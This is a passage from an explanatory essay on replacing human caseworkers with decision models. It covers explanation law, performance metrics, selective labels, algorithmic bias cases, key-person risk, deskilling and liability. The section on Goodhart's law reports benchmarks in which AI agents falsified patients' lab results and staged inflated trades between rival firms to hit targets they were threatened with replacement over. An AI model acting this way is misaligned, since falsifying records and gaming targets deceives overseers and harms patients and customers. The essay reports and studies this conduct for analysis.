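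Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. Scale is one reason to agree. An officer with a strange habit affects about 250 applicants a year, while the same habit in a model could affect all 10,000. Testing a model also takes much less work than testing an officer, so a demand that would be unreasonable for an officer may be only a small burden on the office. Zerilli and colleagues are right that explaining a model's inner workings would rarely help an applicant. But their argument doesn't excuse an office from giving her what a competent officer would have given, a ground for refusal that she can check and dispute.

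### What the law asks for

European law already gives people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. When she asked how the assessment worked, she received information indicating that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet also said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest.

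An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the result, the woman needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year. The EU court instead held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a list of every computing step would not meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company would also have to explain any difference between the results of its stated method and those of its real assessment.

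A company that claims something is a trade secret has to give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

The office might tell the hardship applicant that without the missed rent payment the model would have returned 0.58, enough for a grant. She could then show that the payment wasn't late, or argue that it shouldn't count. But several changes to the inputs might have reversed the refusal, and the office could report the one that looks most respectable. She would be safer if the tribunal could test other changes on the model itself.

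The right in this case covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would not help someone refused by an officer, though other laws might. EU data protection law therefore contains the kind of double standard that Zerilli and colleagues question.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, credit and hiring, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The organisations that supply or use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most systems the Act does not list the entries each log must hold, so a log could comply and still omit the threshold. Six months may also be too short, since the hardship applicant's appeal came up after eight.

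These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Canada's rules for banks and insurers focus on the model as a whole. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that these companies had less than a year to show how their AI makes decisions. In Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, the federal regulator expects them to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and document it from design to retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models. A bank could meet those expectations and still be unable to tell a customer much about why it refused her loan.

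## Can performance targets show that the decisions are good?

A bank that can't explain why it refused one customer might still be able to show that its decisions are good overall. Organisations usually try to show this with key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers they use to judge their own work. Handing every decision to one system produces more of these numbers and makes them more precise. An organisation can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, because it may never learn how the people it refused would have done if accepted, or may be measuring the wrong thing.

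### What the office can measure

Suppose a panel of experienced officers carefully reviews 1,000 of the grants office's old files and concludes that 600 applicants met the hardship test and 400 did not. The office then runs the model on the same files at two different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Grants | Wrongful refusals (of 600) | Wrongful grants (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 560 | 90 (15%) | 50 (12.5%) |
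| 0.25 | 680 | 45 (7.5%) | 125 (31%) |

Lowering the cut-off would halve the wrongful refusals and add 75 wrongful grants, and the office can find this out before the change affects any real applicant. The office can also check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. The lower cut-off would approve 120 more applicants. If their scores average 0.375, about 45 of them should meet the test, and 45 do.

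The office could measure much of this for its officers too. If they decided the same 1,000 files, the office could count both kinds of error, compare groups of applicants, and work out the time and cost per file. It could check the officers' calibration only if they gave probabilities instead of a yes or no. A manager also cannot move an officer's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.25. She can ask the 40 officers to be more generous, but then has to wait to see how they interpret the request.

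Using one system also reduces the number of files the panel must check to measure error rates. If the panel checked all 250 files that one officer decided in a year and found errors in 15%, the officer's underlying error rate could plausibly be from 11% to 19%. If it checked 1,000 of the model's decisions and found the same share of errors, the range would narrow to about 13% to 17%. To measure the error rate of each of the 40 officers that precisely, the panel would have to check 40,000 files, which is four years' worth of applications.

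Unlike a noise audit, these measures require someone to know the right answers. Here a panel of people supplies those answers, though human inconsistency was the reason for considering a model.

### The applicants who never got a loan

A panel can reread a refused hardship application to check the decision, because the office's refusal doesn't affect whether the applicant met the test. But a lender that refuses someone because it expects them not to repay never finds out whether they would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict.

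If an office approves 6,000 of 10,000 loan applications and 300 of the approved loans default, its default rate is 5%. A new model that approved the same 6,000 people and 1,000 of those the office refused would have a default rate between 4.3% (300/7,000), if all 1,000 repaid, and 18.6% (1,300/7,000), if none did. The repayment records alone can't narrow that range, because they don't cover the people the office refused.

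The office could be wrong to assume that the 1,000 would behave like approved borrowers with similar incomes and debts. A loan officer may have refused some of them for a reason that isn't in the database, such as an admission that they were about to lose their job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers see facts that are missing from the data, the data may give only a range for how well a model would do. An exact estimate requires assuming that, among applicants with similar records, approval was unrelated to whether they would have repaid, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

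A more reliable method is to lend to some of the people in question. Suppose the office picks 200 of the 1,000 at random, and 24 of them default (12%). The rate among all 1,000 is then probably between 7.5% and 16.5%, so the new policy's overall default rate is probably between 5.4% and 6.6%. The drawback is that the lender has to make 24 bad loans to find this out.

This problem also arises with human officers, since the lender doesn't know how many good customers they turned away. A KPI that counts only defaults rewards both people and models for refusing too many applicants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies that encountered the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

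### New York's bail judges

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem using the standard example, bail. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come to court. Few places would release defendants at random to find out, so Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the differences between judges in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

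Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants, assigned more or less at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm jail the ten it considers riskiest, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. The lenient judge released all 90, so the records show whether each one missed court. If seven of the ten did, 11 absences remain, compared with the strict judge's 14.

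This comparison can test only what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge did. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm released people the judges had jailed, the researchers had to infer how those people would behave from similar defendants who went free. In their simulation, the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime (including failure to appear in court), or cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people.

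A later paper, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), examines more directly how well individual judges in the same city predict. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Because this is a minimum, the other judges may make such mistakes too. The estimate supports a narrower conclusion than the famous 42% figure, because it shows that some judges predict badly but doesn't measure how much a city would gain by replacing them all.

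The simulation also assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect, whereas judges usually get a recommendation they can ignore. Albright (2024) compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%. The results fit the idea that judges felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the algorithm if things went wrong. A real tool might therefore change jail numbers even if its predictions were no better than the judges' own.

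### The health model that predicted costs

Complete outcome data doesn't help if it records the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The extra care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the model to predict medical costs.

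The model predicted costs well for both racial groups in the study. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

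The researchers found the flaw because they had access that outside auditors rarely get, to the model's inputs, scores and training target and to the patients' medical records. They compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results as well as with costs, then trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

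The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, and this reduced the bias by 84% in those data. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the two teams were still working on the problem when the study came out.

Both sides of the automation debate use this case. Supporters can point out that changing the outcome the model was trained to predict removed most of the bias, and that doctors had reduced it much less. The model referred many patients to doctors, who could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score level would have made it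 26.9%.

Critics can point to the scale, since by industry estimates tools of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year. A hospital could also have tracked the model's accuracy in predicting costs for years without noticing anything wrong. The problem was easy to fix, but work on it began only when someone compared the scores with something other than the model's target.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

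Amsterdam did compare a model with its caseworkers before relying on it. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that caseworkers had been making this choice, and more than half of the investigations they triggered found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality.

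Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

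The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. An imperfect model can't equalise all of these figures at once if two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The same analysis showed that the caseworkers had the opposite bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch citizens. After the city changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, the gap by nationality almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

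In 2023 the city tried the new version of the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, and those the model prompted were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

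The accounts differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a caseworker also reviewed each application, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Without that comparison, a change in who applied could look like a change in the model's accuracy.

The pilot was also small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

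Some of the trouble came from the training data, which covered only people someone had chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was therefore too low. The city could have raised it, but that would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €535,000, and went back to its caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. The project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, including that it assesses applications better than staff. The measurements gave Amsterdam good reason to doubt the model, but they didn't show that the caseworkers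 were fairer.

### When a measure becomes a target

Numbers become less trustworthy when someone's job or contract depends on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the head of the grants office gets a bonus if the tribunal overturns fewer than 5% of the refusals that reach it. Better decisions would lower the overturn rate, but so would paying, before the hearing, every applicant who hires a lawyer. A scoring model has no access to the bonus scheme, but the bonus can still influence the people who choose the model's cut-off. The risk of gaming the target is more direct with AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files), because an office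 may give them the target as a goal.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule would help meet a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The model Minimax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 patients who did not qualify and called the changes "data quality corrections". Across all scenarios, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

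Ordering the agent to meet a target, rather than only stating it, often made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke rules in 45.0% of runs when it was only told the target and in 42.5% when it was ordered to meet it. The setting mattered much more in one pair of similar tasks. Agents preparing results for a journal manipulated them in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents preparing a grant renewal. An auditor who tested only the grant task would have badly underestimated how often agents manipulate results.

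Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of this. When the researchers asked Grok 4.20 to assess its own 49 violations, it rated 46 as unethical. However, the researchers had built loopholes into some scenarios, and other AI models scored the runs without human checks, so the percentages don't predict how often agents misbehave at work. Developers have since released newer models.

One of those newer models, GPT-6 Astra, appears in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA. No evaluated agent misbehaved when told simply to maximise profit. The researchers then told the agents running two rival roasters that they had to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or be replaced. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm booked $30,000 in revenue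 but was no better off.

This kind of trade happened in all three runs with two copies of GPT-6 Astra, but in none of the three in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival firm, because Claude refused. The problem persisted when the target was changed to profit. The two copies of GPT-6 Astra then sold each other single kilograms of coffee for $12,000 and counted the coffee they bought as valuable stock. One turned away real customers to avoid using up its expensive coffee. When the researchers revalued leftover stock at market prices, inflated trades occurred in one run of three instead of all three. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped them.

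People under pressure do the same things. The CoffeeBench paper notes that targets are a common cause of accounting fraud and that accountants already know these schemes from human cases. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees with steep sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. Neither experiment gave people the same tasks as the agents, so the results can't show whether people or agents would cheat more often. They do undermine the idea that replacing staff with AI agents would make KPIs safe from manipulation.

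An office can limit the risk of altered records by separating the jobs of deciding applications, maintaining the files and compiling the quarterly figures. A decision model that only returns a probability can't rewrite an applicant's bank statement, but an agent that does all three jobs could. An auditor who relied on those files might then see only excellent results for the quarter.

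## Does a trained system end the dependence on key people?

Splitting up those jobs works only while the office has people who can do each of them, and people leave. Software teams measure this risk by the bus factor, or truck factor, the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stop a piece of work. In 1994 an employee of a US government institute posted a fake death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, on the language's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

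### Counting who wrote what

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) recount that episode in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, which estimates the bus factor from a project's history of changes. For each file, every developer gets an authorship score:

3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

*FA* is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. *DL* is the number of changes the developer made, and *AC* is the number other people made. A developer counts as an author if the score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and changed it ten more times, and Ben changed it five times. Ana scores 5.46 and Ben scores 3.34, which is 61% of her score, so only Ana is an author. The program then removes developers one at a time, starting with whoever authored the most files, until fewer than half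 the files have an author left. The bus factor is the number of developers removed.

Of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 65% had a bus factor of one or two, while the core of Linux had a bus factor of 57. These figures depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, which installs other programs on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 with its installation recipes and 2 without them.

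Avelino and his co-authors also asked developers whether losing the people identified would put their project in trouble. Developers from 24 of 62 projects agreed, 6 partly agreed, and 27 disagreed, usually because someone else could take over. Two projects had already lost their main author and carried on. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) reports that programs that identify key people are less accurate for projects with a high bus factor and don't account for what people learn in meetings and code reviews.

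The grants office would have a similar blind spot. Suppose only two senior officers out of 40 know how to handle exceptions, such as an applicant who has just left prison and has no bank statements. The other 38 ask them what to do, then sign the decisions themselves. Each officer signs 250 decisions a year, so more than half the decisions would lose their signatory only after 21 officers left. A count based on signatures would therefore put the bus factor at 21, although for exceptions it is two.

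### 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

A trained system seems to solve this problem. The office can fit a model to its past decisions, including those the two senior officers shaped, and store copies of it safely. If the model consists of readable rules, other people can also inspect what it learned.

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), Pollack, Daillak and colleagues tried this with donated kidneys. American organisations that recover kidneys from dead donors offer each one to compatible patients in order of priority. Some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them, and nearly 30% of all kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. An organisation that expects a kidney to go unused can offer it out of sequence, but this skips patients higher on the list.

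The researchers used 100,674 past cases to train models that predict whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated putting a kidney at risk of being wasted as twice as serious as leaving the list unnecessarily, so the list should be left when the chance of early acceptance is below two thirds. They then extracted short rules based on facts such as the donor's age and test results. A rule could settle a case only if the whole 99% confidence interval for its acceptance rate lay on one side of two thirds. On 21,574 kidneys set aside for testing, the rules settled 93.5% of cases. With a more complex model that nobody can read deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 80.2%, nearly as high as the 81.5% that the complex model achieved alone.

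Those decisions came from 113 rules, so doctors could review the rules instead of the individual kidneys. Reviewing the rules at an hour each would take 113 hours, while reviewing all the test cases at five minutes per kidney would take nearly 1,800 hours.

Doctors have not done this review yet. The researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the rules with 20 research papers and guidance documents. It provisionally kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. One of the eight sends some kidneys out of sequence because the donor's blood test suggests kidney injury, even though they score well on a standard quality index. Patients and their doctors had often turned such kidneys down, but the agent cited recent studies in which this kind of injury did not necessarily shorten the transplant's life. If doctors agree, the review will have found a questionable habit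 that was hard to see in thousands of separate decisions.

The agent's verdicts are weak evidence that the other rules are sound. The researchers encouraged it to be permissive when keeping or reversing rules, and they set no standard for rating the papers. The agent also judged most rules in groups, with a script it wrote. Clinical validation has not yet been done, and the models predict whether someone will accept a kidney, not whether the transplant will succeed.

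The method would also be least helpful with exceptions, for which the grants office most needs its two senior officers, because exceptions are rare and leave few past cases to learn from. If the office had granted 20 of 30 applications from people just out of prison, the 99% interval for the underlying rate would run from 43% to 84%. With a cut-off of 50%, which falls inside that interval, the rule would have to pass these applications to a person, and the office would still need someone who knew what to do. A decision model like Jev would return an answer for them, but it has no list of rules for the office to review.

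### The engineer and the supplier

Suppose the office adopts the model and only one engineer knows how to retrain and check it. If she leaves, the model will still decide applications the next morning, so losing her is less disruptive at first than losing two senior officers. The problem comes when the law or applicants' circumstances change and nobody can update the model. In the kidney data, the share of organs accepted within 100 offers fell by about 14 percentage points between the earliest and latest periods that Pollack and colleagues compared. A model that nobody could update would have kept predicting the old acceptance rate.

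Hiring a second engineer may not solve the office's problem if an AI agent wrote most of the software around the model, because both engineers may have approved code that neither understands. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that this makes bus-factor estimates meaningless, because they assume that whoever added a piece of code knows how it works. The practice is already common. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. It also points out that once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask about the change.

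Wheeler offers no new data, and "meaningless" probably goes too far, since someone who approved a file is still more likely to understand it than someone who has never opened it. But there is some evidence that approval can be shallow. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students who built software with AI agents reported reading a median of 30% of the generated code before adding it to their projects, and 15 reported reading a fifth or less. Professionals may be more careful. Wheeler suggests measuring understanding directly, for example by asking people to predict what a system will do with new inputs. The office could ask the second engineer to retrain the model while the first is on holiday.

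An office that rents its model also depends on a supplier, which can raise the price, change the model without notice or withdraw it. Avelino and colleagues describe an Android app that GitHub released and later stopped maintaining. One employee had written 78% of its source files. By 2015 three people were looking after the app in their spare time, and it had had no new release for more than a year. They could continue because the code was public, but customers of a hosted model have no copy to keep using if the supplier withdraws it.

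Retiring a model also limits what an auditor can do. If the supplier withdraws the model in September and the tribunal hears a refused applicant's appeal in November, the decision record will still show her score, but nobody can rerun the old model with her missed rent payment removed to see whether the score changes. A newer model might give a different result, but that wouldn't explain why the old one refused her. A retired officer could still appear before the tribunal, though she might not remember the case well.

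An office can reduce this risk by choosing a model it can keep. As Rao and Callison-Burch note, Perplexity's Decider has open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model. The office could store a copy and run it even after Perplexity stopped offering it, provided it also kept suitable hardware and an engineer who knew how to use it. It would then depend somewhat less on the supplier but more on the engineer.

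### Do people lose the skill?

If the model fails or disappears, the office needs people who can decide applications without it. The best-known evidence that such skills fade comes from a colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres as they introduced software that highlights possible growths. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

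Zhou, a gastroenterologist, lists several reasons for caution. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients also differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

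Others dispute what the drop means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is unavailable or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a published reply, the Polish team said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

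A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
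|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the experienced doctors' results are still consistent with a drop from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore have been temporary. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection either, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved with experience over such a long period.

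All these doctors kept examining patients, with or without help. A grants office that replaced its 40 officers would lose most of their skill when they left, whether or not doctors get worse at spotting polyps. New staff would have no ordinary cases to learn on, a problem that *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls "never-skilling". The office could have people decide 500 applications a year without seeing the model's answer, but at 250 applications per officer, that would keep only two officers in practice.

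### When everyone gets the same mistake

Suppose the law changes and the new rule affects 1,000 of the office's applicants. If 2 of the 40 officers misread it and wrongly refuse every affected applicant they handle, they refuse about 50 people. If the office's only model gets the rule wrong in the same way, it refuses all 1,000.

The model may be no worse on average. If each officer has a 5% chance of misreading the rule and the model has the same chance, the expected number of wrongful refusals is 50 either way. With the model, there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 1,000. The model's mistake is also easier to repair, because one correction fixes every future decision and the office can rerun the 1,000 files. With officers, the office has to find out which two misread the rule. The officers' mistake is easier to notice, though, because their refusals would stand out beside their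 colleagues' approvals. If the model refuses everyone, a supervisor has no approvals to compare with the refusals.

A second model could provide that contrast, but only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

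Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem with decision models. On Jev's most confident errors in marking written work, language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may come from unwritten marking conventions that the human raters shared. Even so, an office that used a language model to check Jev's confident refusals might catch few of the wrong ones.

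### Many organisations, one model

The same problem can spread across organisations. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. Each company's error rate is 20% either way, but if all three reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers, whereas if each rejects a different pair, everyone still has a chance somewhere.

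They found this pattern in commercial systems that recognise speech, emotions in faces and the tone of text. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). They all failed on 12.9%. Some recordings may be harder than others, and people share mistakes too. When the researchers compared models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the dermatologists' were about equally alike across skin tones.

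Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). Competent recruiters would leave more applicants than that without an interview, because they would agree that some were unsuitable. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. If all 20 firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none.

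A shared model can also hurt the organisations that use it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that overall welfare can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each organisation used before. Organisations that share an algorithm make correlated errors, so they lose the benefit of independent judgements.

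Raghavan has since defended shared models against some of their critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With a shared algorithm, the first firm to hire takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcome depends on a single ranking. They accept that different algorithms can pool more information, but note that one system could combine them if that proved practical.

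Their reply to the worry about exclusion assumes a fixed number of jobs. They acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs when the firms used different algorithms. Hardship grants are closer to that case, because everyone who meets the test should get one unless the budget runs out. Someone the office wrongly refuses might turn to a charity that runs its own fund, but if the charity has bought the same model and applies it to the same question, it will probably refuse her too.

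## When does liability reward an organisation for automating?

A wrongly refused applicant may have a legal claim, but the office pays only if she can prove the mistake. Logs and reruns make a model's mistakes easier to prove than an officer's. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes than the officers and still cost the office more in compensation.

### Paying more for fewer mistakes

A simple estimate of what an organisation will have to pay is

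expected liability = decisions × error rate × share of errors proved × damages.

Suppose the law gives $20,000 to anyone who can prove that the office wrongly refused them. The officers wrongly refuse 600 of 10,000 applicants (6%). Their notes are sparse, so only 2% of those 600 can prove it, and the office pays 12 people a total of $240,000. A model wrongly refuses only 300 applicants (3%), but its records let 10% of those 300 prove the error, so the office pays 30 people a total of $600,000.

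The model makes half as many errors, but five times the share of them are proved, so the organisation pays two and a half times as much. It would pay the same with or without the model if 4% of the model's errors were proved ($240,000 ÷ (300 × $20,000)).

Applicants are better off with the model, which leaves 270 wrongly refused people without compensation, compared with 588 under the officers. If $20,000 is a fair measure of the harm, mistakes cost applicants $12 million a year with the officers and $6 million with the model. The office pays 2% of that cost with the officers ($240,000) and 10% with the model ($600,000), so a manager who looks only at the legal budget would keep the officers. Alternatively, she might buy the model and keep poor records. If deleting logs early cut the share of errors proved to 3%, the office would pay $180,000 in compensation, less than it pays with the officers.

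Lawmakers could offset this by reducing damages for organisations that test their systems and keep good records. In this example, cutting damages for each of the model's errors from $20,000 to $8,000 would make the two bills equal, but each successful applicant would receive $12,000 less. Lawmakers could instead make the officers' mistakes easier to prove. If applicants could prove 5% of them, the organisation would pay $600,000 in damages whether it used the officers or the model.

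The formula leaves out claims from people the office was right to refuse. Good records help defeat those claims. If the office loses 20 of them a year because the officers' notes are thin, the officers' total rises to $640,000. If the model's records reduce that to one, the model's total is $620,000. So records are more likely to protect an organisation where many claims are groundless than where most are justified. Real figures are hard to find because nobody can count undiscovered errors.

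### Credit scores and mortgages

American credit law has long treated tested scoring systems differently from other ways of deciding. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognises a category of systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". According to testimony from the Federal Reserve (2010), such a system must be based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period, and its purpose must be to assess credit risk for legitimate business reasons. The lender must also develop and validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The regulation calls every other system "judgmental", even if a computer runs it.

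The advantage of qualifying is small because, according to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, the distinction matters only for the use of an applicant's age. A validated system may use age as a predictor, as long as being 62 or over doesn't count against an applicant. In a judgmental system, the lender may consider age only to assess something relevant to creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower will retire before paying off the loan. The rule therefore rewards validation, and a lender that replaces its loan officers with an untested model gains nothing. The copy of the regulation that Lexaris, a legal database, stored in September 2026 still contained the definition.

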